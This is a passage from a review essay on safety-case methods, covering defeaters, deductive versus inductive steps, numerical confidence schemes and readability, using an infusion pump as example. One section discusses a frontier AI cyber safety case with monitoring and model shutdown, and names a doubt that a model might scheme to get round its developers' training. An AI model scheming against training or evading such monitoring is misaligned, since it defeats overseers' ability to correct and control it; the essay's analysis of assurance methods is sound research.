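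In one of Graydon's examples, the evidence is a set of software test results. The doubt that engineers tested the wrong version counts the same as the doubt that stray electrical errors corrupted the report inside the word processor. Goodenough and colleagues had themselves shown that the same gap in testing can score 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst divides the program.

Their main defence is that readers should look at the doubts that remain rather than the number, and they assume that developers won't pad the list with trivial ones. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. Most doubts may be similar enough in importance for counting to work, but he found no study that had tested this.

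Later writers have mostly stopped giving every doubt equal weight. In a worked example with invented figures, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calculates that refuting one doubt adds 0.08 to the probability of the main claim and refuting another adds only 0.03. *Certus* (2025), which describes a language for calculating confidence in a case, treats the credibility of a doubt as a matter of degree.

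The list of doubts is still useful without the score. An assessor who reads that the nurses may bypass the limits when nobody is watching knows what to ask for next, which a score of "4|5" doesn't show. Rushby agrees that looking for doubts is an excellent way to test a case, but he objects to making them the main content of the case. The best doubts come from asking how the system is supposed to work, which requires an argument that explains it. Also, nobody can tell when a list of doubts is complete.

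### Writing doubts down

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that the doubts in published safety cases are often too vague to investigate. Several amounted to "unless it doesn't work". From 46 papers and their own experience, they derived 16 criteria for recording a doubt and turned them into a one-page form organised by six questions. A card for the pump might contain the following:

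- **What:** Nurses may bypass the dose limits. This affects the claim about wrong rates. It came from incident reports on a similar pump.
- **Why:** The trial assumed that nurses behave the same way unobserved. If they don't, a typing error could kill a patient.
- **Who:** A nurse and a human-factors engineer raised it.
- **When:** On busy shifts, after the pump enters service.
- **Where:** In the limit-override function, on adult wards.
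- **How:** The pump logs every override and the hospital reviews the log monthly. The remaining risk is an overdose between reviews.

Each card also has a version number and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. The form records severity, which is not part of the score, and it requires a reason when someone dismisses a doubt.

In one of the two worked examples, a drone merges data from several sensors to detect other aircraft. Its safety argument assumes that merging makes detection more reliable. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make the same errors together, so merging their data makes detection less reliable. The card also records that the fix isn't available on every model of the drone. One entry lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a 2-second limit without explaining how, a slip an assessor can spot because the figures are written down.

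Gohar and colleagues warn that developers could use the form for "defeater hacking", filling in cards for minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones so that the case looks robust. They have shown that the form can describe doubts in quite different fields, but they have not yet studied how other people use it.

### Must each step entail its conclusion?

Supporters of Assurance 2.0 also look for and record doubts, so the two camps agree about much of the work. They disagree about whether a finished argument may contain a step whose subclaims strongly support its claim without entailing it.

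Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence on safety cases. In deductive logic, people can check the reasoning separately from the subject matter, and anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Toulmin gave up this separation, which Rushby thinks makes sense only in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises. Engineers are often unsure of the facts, such as whether nurses bypass the limits, but this is doubt about a premise and doesn't require a different kind of reasoning.

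The best reply is that nobody can write down all the premises. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought such lists of exceptions raised a problem for scientific laws, though other philosophers disagree. The claim that the pump's circuit cuts the motor also has exceptions that nobody can list in full. An engineer who approves the circuit judges from experience that the unlisted ones are too rare to matter. On this view, "probably, unless..." is an accurate report of that judgement, and a deductive step overstates it.

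Discussing the metal bar, Rushby concedes that claiming to have listed every condition that matters is, philosophically, "hubris". He would make the claim anyway because he expects it to provoke reviewers into looking for another condition, though he cites no experiment that supports this. Toulmin's rebuttals would also give reviewers something to challenge. The rebuttal "unless busy nurses bypass the limits" and the side-claim "nurses do not bypass the limits" concern the same fact, but Rushby would want evidence for the side-claim, whereas an author can write the rebuttal and add "probably" without giving evidence.

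Trudy Govier's objection concerns how people interpret other people's arguments. Leo Groarke, a defender of deductivism, reads "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted" as a deductive argument with the unstated premise that no politicians can be trusted. Shecaira (2018) finds it implausible that the argument contains that premise. The speaker may have meant only that politicians often lie. Govier argues more generally in *Is a Theory of Argument Possible* that a reconstructed argument can be clear and cogent without accurately representing the original. According to Blair (2013), in *Govier's "Informal Logic"*, she also rejects the assumption that every argument is either deductive or inductive.

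Arguments from analogy are her main example of a third type. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, opposes adding a hidden premise to make them deductive. Engineers often use analogies. The pump's developer might argue that the new valve is like the one in an earlier model, which has worked for ten years. An assessor could add the premise "any valve like the old one works as well as the old one" and reject the argument because that premise is false when the tubing is stiffer. But the developer never made that claim. If the assessor instead added a better premise and accepted the argument, they would be doing the developer's work.

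The objection has little force against developers who write their own deductive steps, because nobody is reinterpreting them, but it applies to an assessor who receives a case written in the ordinary style, as most cases are. The assessor can avoid the problem by asking the developer which premise they meant.

Developers may find that the premises they can support well don't entail the conclusion, while premises strong enough to entail it have poor evidence. Rushby considers an argument from either set of premises inadequate, and says the developer should change the design if nobody can find a better argument. That rule is reasonable for an airliner but would be severe for a ship's spare part.

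*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) combines parts of both views. It treats every claim as true, false or uncertain. Assessors may call a claim true only if their knowledge is strong, which means the evidence points one way after a search for counter-evidence, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method is sound. If the side-claim that justifies a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the subclaims are. Developers may also assume a claim if someone can enforce it or detect when it fails. The pump's maker might do this for the dose limits if the pump reported every override immediately. This method is stricter than the inductive view because Hafver and colleagues would not accept any argument with an uncertainty left in it. They have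 not yet tested it on real cases.

### What the choice changes for the pump

Suppose two assessors receive the first version of the pump case. One requires deductive steps, and won't accept the step from three controlled hazards to a safe pump until the developer supplies evidence that the list of hazards is complete. The other asks how strongly the three controlled hazards support the conclusion. The support looks strong, so this assessor could approve the case without considering a fourth hazard. An assessor who insisted on Toulmin's rebuttals, or on a claim point at that step, would also ask whether the list is complete, but the inductive view doesn't require this.

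The claim about nurses could divide the two assessors the other way. Both know that the trial provides little evidence about unobserved nurses. The first would record an unsupported side-claim and refuse the case until someone had observed a real ward. The second could call the support moderate and recommend a limited release on two wards, with staff checking every override. This may be the quicker way to get the missing evidence, which has to come from real wards, but it exposes patients to a pump that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The first assessor could approve the same release if the developer wrote a separate case for it, with a narrower top claim and the staff checks as a premise.

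The two assessors' reports would also differ. An inductive assessor might write only that "the argument is not strong enough", and the developer wouldn't know what to fix. If the report instead said "you have no evidence that nurses behave the same way unobserved", as a deductive assessor's might, the developer would know what evidence to collect. An inductive assessor should be this specific too, and can be just as easily.

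Rushby expects the gap between inductive and deductive assessors to narrow under hard questioning. When a reviewer finds a doubt that undermines an inductive step, the developer normally adds the missing condition as a premise, and after enough rounds the step becomes deductive. The assessors would then differ only over steps where they still feel some doubt but can't say what it is about. The inductive assessor must judge from experience how large that doubt is.

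## Can confidence in a case be given as a number?

An assessor who accepts inductive steps has to judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim. A word like "moderate" can mean different things to different readers, so several groups of researchers have tried to use numbers instead. In most of their schemes, confidence in a claim is the probability the assessor assigns to it being true, which makes it a judgement about the argument and not a measurement of the system.

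Confidence in a claim is easy to confuse with a probability inside the claim. "The infusion pump gives a dangerous overdose in fewer than one infusion in a million" is a claim about the pump, and an assessor might be 90% confident in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, uses the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in this one.

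### What a number would be good for

More testing usually reduces doubt but always costs money, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people often strike this balance informally and may not state it. Describing confidence in words can also mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials read the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

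Numbers can mislead too, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers were seriously worried that its rubber seals would not work in the cold, but managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown.

A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby take from international nuclear guidance shows how much doubt about an argument can matter:

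R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The expected risk is P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, where P is the confidence that the argument is right, R₁ is the risk if it is right, and R₂ is the risk without it. Suppose the pump's case implies one dangerous overdose per million infusions, and a pump without a sound case would cause 100. An assessor who is 95% confident in the case should expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about six per million. About five of those six come from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Redesigning the pump so that the case implied a tenth of the risk would therefore only lower the total to about five. If better evidence raised confidence to 99% instead, the total would fall to about two.

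Numbers could also help a developer decide where to collect more evidence, and how much less to collect for a system that can do less harm. These uses only require comparing claims or versions of a case, but a decision to put a system into service requires the number itself to be right.

### Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. For each node, the assessor supplies the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes with arrows pointing to it. A program then calculates the remaining probabilities and updates them when new evidence arrives.

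The main advantage is that the network can represent doubts with a common cause. Suppose the pump's developer used one flow meter to test both the motor circuit and the valve, and the assessor is 90% sure the meter was accurate. If it was, the claim about each part is 99% likely to be true, and if it wasn't, only 59%. Each claim is then 95% likely to be true, and both are 92% likely to be true. Multiplying 95% by 95% gives only 90%, because it ignores that the two claims tend to be true or false together. The disadvantage is that somebody has to notice that both tests relied on the same meter. An ordinary safety argument doesn't show such dependencies, so Bloomfield and Rushby think no program can derive a good network from the argument alone.

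Dempster-Shafer theory separates lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. An assessor might give 0.6 of their belief to "nurses keep to the dose limits" and 0.1 to "they don't", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The claim then has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.9, which is one minus the belief in its opposite. With ordinary probabilities, the assessor would have to divide the uncommitted 0.3 between the two. The theory can also combine evidence from several sources, but researchers have proposed many rules for doing this and have not settled on one.

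Subjective logic builds on the same idea. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, plus a base rate, the probability someone would assign before seeing any evidence. With r observations for a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)  
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)  
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

| Invented evidence from the pump case | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
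|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 nurses, none of whom bypassed the limits | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 20 nurses, 4 of whom bypassed the limits | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 400 tests of the motor circuit, all successful | 0.995 | 0 | 0.005 |

The formulas count observations but don't account for their relevance. Observing twenty nurses keep to the limits on a mock ward gives a belief of 0.91, even if they did so only because someone was watching. The assessor has to add uncertainty by hand, and the formulas don't determine how much.

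*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends subjective logic to a whole argument. Every claim, assumption and item of evidence gets an opinion, and every link gets two, one for how credible the conclusion is if its support holds and one for if it doesn't. In the paper's small worked example, each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the links. With more mixed evidence, belief falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

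A decision-maker can learn more from these three figures than from one probability, because high uncertainty is a reason to collect more evidence and high disbelief is a reason to change the system. But some of the operations assume that the items of evidence are independent, which Herd and colleagues admit is often false, for instance when several measurements use the same data. Larger arguments also need people to supply more opinions about links.

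Subjective logic can also keep confidence up to date after a system enters service. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried this on software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing before release, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In a driving simulator, a monitor compared the share of cones missed in each video frame with a limit. Confidence rose slowly while the software stayed within the limit and dropped at once when it didn't. The researchers chose this asymmetry because a standard statistical update lowers confidence less after a single failure. The pump's maker could use the log of dose-limit overrides to update confidence in the same way.

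### Two simple rules

In earlier work on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby gave two much simpler ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims and side-claim. The product rule multiplies these confidences together, which is correct if the doubts are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence, and subtracts the total from one, counting any result below zero as zero. This gives a lower bound on confidence in the claim, however the doubts are related.

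Suppose an assessor of the pump case has 0.95 confidence in each of the three claims that a hazard is controlled, and 0.90 confidence in the side-claim that there are no other hazards. The table compares this case with a longer one that has twenty hazards.

| Rule | Three hazards | Twenty hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.95³ × 0.90 = 0.77 | 0.95²⁰ × 0.90 = 0.32 |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (3 × 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.75 | 1 − (20 × 0.05 + 0.10) is below zero, so 0 |

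Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these rules for general use in December 2025. Confidence falls at each level up the argument, so the top claim of a large case always scores very low. The result also hardly depends on how the argument works. Adding a claim lowers the score, even if the claim makes the case more thorough. If the pump's developer found the concentration hazard, fitted a barcode scanner and added a fourth claim at 0.95, the product would drop from 0.77 to 0.73. Confidence in the side-claim would have to rise from 0.90 to about 0.95 to bring the product back to 0.77.

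They explain that subclaims work differently in logic and in probability. In a deductive step, every subclaim must be true, whatever the developer's reason for including it. The reason does affect confidence, because two subclaims may cover different dangers or give separate grounds for believing the same thing.

But the low figures partly reflect real doubt. If someone has an independent 5% doubt about the claim for each of twenty hazards, and any one of the hazards could kill a patient, the chance that all twenty claims are true is about 0.36, before counting doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete. The assessor should want much more than 95% confidence in each claim.

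### Matching the rule to the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend starting from all the scenarios in which a claim could be false. Each subclaim eliminates some of them, and the right formula depends on how the eliminated scenarios overlap. In the table, c is confidence in a subclaim, d is doubt (1 − c), and w is the share of the total risk that a subclaim covers.

| How the subclaims are related | Confidence in the claim above | Example from the pump |
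|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent grounds for the same claim | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × … | Fault tests and a separate design analysis of the motor circuit |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the risk | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … | The hazards |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | At least the largest c | A second batch of the same fault tests |
| Cumulative: each depends on the ones before it | c₁ × (c₂ if the first is true) × (c₃ if the first two are true) … | The pump sounds an alarm, a nurse hears it, and the nurse stops the infusion in time |

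The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim and may apply a further adjustment for doubt about the inference.

The formula used to combine confidence in subclaims can affect the result more than the individual confidence values. For three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate an overall confidence of 0.55 by sum of doubts, 0.61 by the product, 0.9 if the subclaims are contained and 0.997 if they are diverse. An assessor therefore has to justify the formula at least as carefully as the confidence in each subclaim.

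The formula for diverse subclaims can give an odd result when there is weak support for the side-claim that the methods are independent enough. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but with only 90% confidence in the side-claim, this falls to 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and extra favourable evidence shouldn't make anyone less confident. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But the tests are just as good if the two methods turn out not to be independent, so the assessor should report at least 95%, as the formula for contained subclaims gives.

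The partitioned formula is the right one for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a further part for several hazards occurring together. If confidence in every part of the pump case is 0.95, the weighted average is also 0.95, and multiplying by 0.90 for the side-claim gives 0.86. The result would be the same with twenty hazards, so a longer list no longer lowers the score.

The weights also show where more evidence would help most. Suppose wrong rates account for 60% of the risk and software runaway for 10%. If confidence in the claim about wrong rates dropped to 0.80, the pump's score would fall from 0.86 to 0.77. The same drop for software runaway would lower the score only to 0.84. The developer should therefore watch nurses on a real ward before running more tests on the motor circuit.

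However, the weighted average does not seem to be the right measure for the pump's top claim. It gives the chance that the pump copes with one hazard picked at random according to the weights. But a pump in use for years will probably meet all the hazards, and the top claim requires it to cope every time. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, three claims have confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%. Their weighted average is 90.5%, but the chance that all three are true can't be more than 80%.

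The pump case has four premises: the three hazard claims and the side-claim. Without knowing how the doubts are related, an assessor can say only that the probability that all four are true is between 0.75 (one minus the sum of the doubts) and 0.90 (the confidence in the weakest premise). The partitioned result of 0.86 and the old product rule's 0.77 both fall in this range. The product has a clearer meaning for this claim, but the average is more useful for deciding which hazard to work on.

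### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods from fifteen papers to see whether any was good enough to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages.

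Most of the papers offered only an example in which the method gave a plausible answer. Two methods had some evidence from studies with people. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one method's results differed from the students' own judgements by about one step on a five-point scale, but its developers had tuned it on the same data. In a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about the other method, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway doubted that the experts could know this without data on how well the method worked.

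They then reproduced each paper's example where they could and changed it to see whether the answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and formulas to make it harder to accuse them of misusing a method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three papers, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit the test.

In one counterexample, a Dempster-Shafer method gave the top claim a sufficiency score of 0.80 for a system with 21 hazards, all with good evidence. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very bad, with sufficiency of 0.05 and insufficiency of 0.90. The top claim's score fell only to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. A method like this could approve the pump's safety case even if the valve had failed its tests, provided the case covered enough other hazards.

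They next merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or its evidence. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, and the argument became unacceptable. Engineers have some freedom to count two similar dangers as one hazard or two, so the result depended on a choice that had nothing to do with safety.

Another method used a Bayesian network to combine the hazard claims with confidence that the hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. The method would therefore still give high confidence in the pump's safety when an assessor was almost certain that its hazard list was incomplete.

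Another method used four questions about the people who compile a hazard log, including whether the checker is independent and whether there is information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers known to be hopelessly incompetent who worked independently and attended their training. Records of their incompetence count as information about their competence, so the method could give very high confidence in their work.

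Graydon and Holloway also found that the papers had no trustworthy source for the probabilities and weights that people must supply, and mostly didn't explain what to do with the result. A score of 80% might be far too low to approve a system or more than enough. They concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to field a critical system without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. Such evidence would have to show that different people get similar results, that harmless differences in how an argument is written don't change the score much, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They did not argue that the underlying mathematics was wrong.

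### Does checking the logic first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures happen because the methods calculate confidence in arguments not yet found to be sound. In Assurance 2.0, people deal with doubts and check the logic before calculating confidence. They would not accept a claim with very bad evidence as true, so the 21-hazard case would never reach the calculation. An assessor with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would reject the side-claim for the same reason. If someone did the calculation anyway, multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim would bring confidence in the system close to zero.

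This deals well with the extreme cases, but less extreme ones can still get through. Suppose the assessors of a twenty-hazard case accept every claim as true, with confidence of 0.99 in nineteen and 0.80 in the last. If the hazards carry equal weight, the average is 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning numbers will expose weak claims like the last one, and it may, because someone has to write down 0.80. But a manager who sees only the average would not know about the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product and sum-of-doubts rules as extra checks, since a single weak claim lowers those scores much more. In this example the product would be 0.66.

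Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about the choice of hazards is less convincing. In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally and confidence in smaller pieces would change. Their own formula allows a better reply. If the first subclaim carried half of the risk, each of the ten pieces should carry a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%. The problem arises only if the assessor gives every subclaim equal weight, as the published examples did with hazards. The assessor still has to find weights that reflect the risk.

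Bloomfield and Rushby's reply also lacks the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Avoiding known counterexamples makes a method more plausible, but they report no trial in which several assessors applied the new formulas to the same case, or in which the scores predicted anything. They present the calculation as a supplement to logical assessment and a way to compare alternatives, and these uses need less evidence than deciding to accept a system.

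### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway also doubted that people could apply the methods to a full-sized case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimated how much work three methods take. One uses a Bayesian network, one uses Dempster-Shafer theory, and the third is Diemert and Weber's own language, Certus, which lets people use words such as "high" instead of probabilities.

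One study represented a safety case as a regular tree and based its size on six published cases, which averaged 370 nodes. It then counted the decisions a user would have to make in the worst case, where the user sets everything by hand, and in the average case, where a tool supplies sensible defaults for four out of five argument steps. The results below are for a case with 357 nodes.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
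|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Diemert and Weber assumed the times instead of measuring them, allowing five minutes to judge an item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about an argument step. The model has 132 items of evidence, so judging them takes 11 of the 13 or 14 hours. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because it needs two judgements for each item. Two days of work would be little for a nuclear plant or an aircraft, but if each judgement took an hour, which seems more realistic for something like the mock-ward trial, the evidence alone would take more than three weeks with any of the methods. The counts of decisions are therefore more reliable than the hours, although they treat hard and easy decisions alike.

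*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the qualitative information in a case to a single reliable figure.

### A trial on an AI safety case

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried the older Assurance 2.0 rules on part of a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. The case was a published template for arguing that a model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One branch covers new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance. Its claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues added details to this branch and chose illustrative probabilities.

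| Subclaim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within the next five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They gave a confidence of 0.8 to a further side-claim, that the three activities follow each other without delay. The product rule gives a confidence of 0.17 in the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero, because the doubts add up to 1.5.

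Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take to reach 95% confidence. If all seven inputs were equal, each would have to be about 99.3% under either rule. They thought this would be extremely hard to achieve because some inputs are predictions about people, such as whether executives would really switch off a profitable model. The branch is also only a small part of the case, so a complete argument would need still higher confidence in each part.

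The newer method doesn't improve the result. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked this example and found that its subclaims are cumulative, since the developer can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. The correct formula is therefore the same multiplication as before, which gives 0.22 before counting the side-claim about delay. The score is low because the inputs are low and the plan needs every stage to work. A developer could raise it by adding a safeguard that works even when monitoring fails.

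Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more repeatable way to get the inputs. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett's team replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the website's forecasts did.

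They next asked the panel how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber case was to turn out to be justified. Seven, including the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, got between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the developers' training, got 19%. In ten repeated runs, the estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

This shows that the panel gives similar answers each time, but not that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The test questions were also about public events, and people can check an election forecast soon after the vote. It is much harder to check whether a company would follow its own shutdown plan. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to use human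 experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

They also proposed a formula for deciding which doubt to investigate first:

priority = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

Each term can also have a weight. With equal weights, the doubt about detecting attacks scored (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and the doubt about the shutdown plan scored (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The gain in confidence hardly affects either score because it is much smaller than the probability. A doubt that is almost certainly justified and easy to investigate would rank high even if it made no difference to the top claim. Multiplying the probability by the gain, instead of adding them, would avoid this. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how much the order depends on the weights. They also deal separately with doubts that threaten the logic of the case, and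 put those first.

They concluded, much as Bloomfield and Rushby had about the older rules, that the figures are useful for comparisons and "what if" experiments but not as absolute measures of confidence. They still found the process worthwhile because it made them examine each part of the argument. They also suggested moving some of the uncertainty into the top claim. For example, a developer might argue that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than a stated loss is below a stated percentage, rather than that the risk is acceptable. This claim is weaker, so confidence in it could be higher, and the developer could support it with data and theories specific to the system.

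Someone would still have to decide how much confidence in that claim is enough. Barrett and colleagues leave the threshold to future work and note that even 95% could be far too low for a system that could cause very serious harm.

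## What makes a case comprehensible, and to whom

A manager can read "95% confidence" without knowing the argument behind the figure. Def Stan 00-56 requires the case itself to be comprehensible, but researchers have studied this property less than whether a case is compelling or valid. They have mostly compared ways of laying out an argument, and have written much less about who needs to understand it or how to tell whether those people do.

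Asking readers whether they understand a safety case is not a reliable way to find out. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, cites a psychological finding called the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complicated thing in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer can likewise believe they understand a safety case because it reads fluently. A better test is to give readers a task they could do only if they understood the case.

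### Four readers and their tasks

The right task depends on what the reader has to do with the case. The table gives examples for the infusion pump.

| Reader | What they must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who maintains or changes the pump | Predict when the argument stops holding | If a supplier offers stiffer tubing, the engineer sees that the tests of the clamping valve no longer apply |
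| Assessor | Find the weakest point | The assessor picks out the side-claim that there are no other hazards |
| Official accountable for using it | Restate the argument and the doubts they are accepting | The hospital's medical director can say that nobody knows how nurses treat the dose limits when unobserved |
| Patients and the public | Restate what the case covers | A parent can tell that it covers adult wards only |

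Someone may be able to do one of these things and not another. The medical director could restate the pump argument accurately and still not notice that it omits the concentration hazard, because the argument is just as easy to follow without it.

The Ministry of Defence also distinguishes between readers, through its rules about documents. The full safety case may never reach the ministry. People accountable for buying the equipment get a safety case report, those who integrate or operate it get an "information set safety summary", and those accountable for it in service get a "command summary". The contractor must put enough into the information set safety summary for its readers to carry out their safety responsibilities. This is close to a test based on the reader's task, but it covers only how much information the summary contains. The word "comprehensible" applies to the full case,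 which many of these readers will not read. None of the eight documents on the standard's list is for the public.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) says that the argument should be comprehensible to all stakeholders. It lists the "essay in the box" and "oversimplification" among authors' common errors. An author who tries to avoid one can easily commit the other, and the right amount of text depends on the reader.

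### One case or several

At two minutes per node, reading a 370-node case, the average size in Diemert and Weber's sample, would take about 12 hours, not counting the evidence. Critics have called safety cases "impenetrable tomes", and Inge and colleagues often find long reports about minor equipment that poses little hazard. Adapting a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, they say it is far easier to write a case so complicated that its deficiencies aren't obvious than one so simple that it obviously has none. They also point out that safety case writers are often consultants with little access to the design or to the people who use the system. Such a case may be hard to understand because its writer didn't understand the system.

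The defence standard prefers a single case, which would be even longer if it had to contain everything. Inge and colleagues think it impractical for a warship's operator to sign off a separate case for each component, so they want component cases to feed into one overall argument that the operator endorses. GSN has symbols for linking arguments in this way. An "away goal" is a claim in one argument that a separate module supports, and a "contract" records how the two fit together and under what conditions.

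Suppose a hospital wrote a case for giving drugs safely on its wards, with the pump maker's case as a module. The medical director would need to read only the hospital's argument and the contract, which would specify adult wards and the approved table of dose limits. Both documents might be short and clear. But a bag with ten times the intended concentration is a hazard that arises between the pharmacy and the pump, so each author could assume the other had dealt with it. Somebody still has to argue about how the parts work together, and that argument is hard to shorten.

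### Diagrams and text

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) recounts the usual complaints about prose, which are that it is ambiguous and that cross-references interrupt the argument. Supporters of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) say that diagrams solve these problems. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), the main benefit for organisations that adopted GSN was that people on a project understood the safety argument better. Those organisations chose the notation, so their experience is weak evidence about everyone else.

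In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway, who worked at NASA, sided with readers who, like him, find diagrams confusing. He pointed out that lawyers and philosophers argue almost entirely in prose. He then rewrote a small GSN argument in five kinds of text. The argument was that a control system is safe because its developers dealt with three hazards and wrote its software to the right standard.

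| Format | What it looks like | Likely effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prose | Ordinary paragraphs | Easy to start reading, but the structure can get lost |
| Structured prose | Paragraphs that label each claim and item of evidence | Stiffer, with a clearer structure |
| Outline | Numbered, indented claims with evidence beneath | Shows at a glance what supports what |
| Mathematical proof | Numbered statements, each with its reason alongside | Shows exactly what each step depends on |
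| LISP style | Nested brackets, as in the programming language LISP | Suits software, but a person needs a key to the abbreviated names |

Holloway didn't test these formats on readers, but two slips in his examples hint at how they differ. In the prose version, he writes that all identified hazards have been "identified or sufficiently mitigated", and it is easy to miss that the second "identified" must have been meant as "eliminated". In the proof version, the step concluding that all three hazards are under control cites the lines about the second and third hazards but not the line about the first. A reader can catch that by checking the line numbers, even without knowing what the system does.

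The pump argument in proof format would look like this:

| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. A wrong rate will not lead to a dangerous overdose | Mock-ward trial |
| 2. Software runaway will not lead to one | Fault tests |
| 3. Free flow will not lead to one | Bench tests |
| 4. There are no other hazards | |
| 5. The pump will not give a dangerous overdose on adult wards | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The blank beside line 4 is hard to miss, as long as the developer remembers to write line 4.

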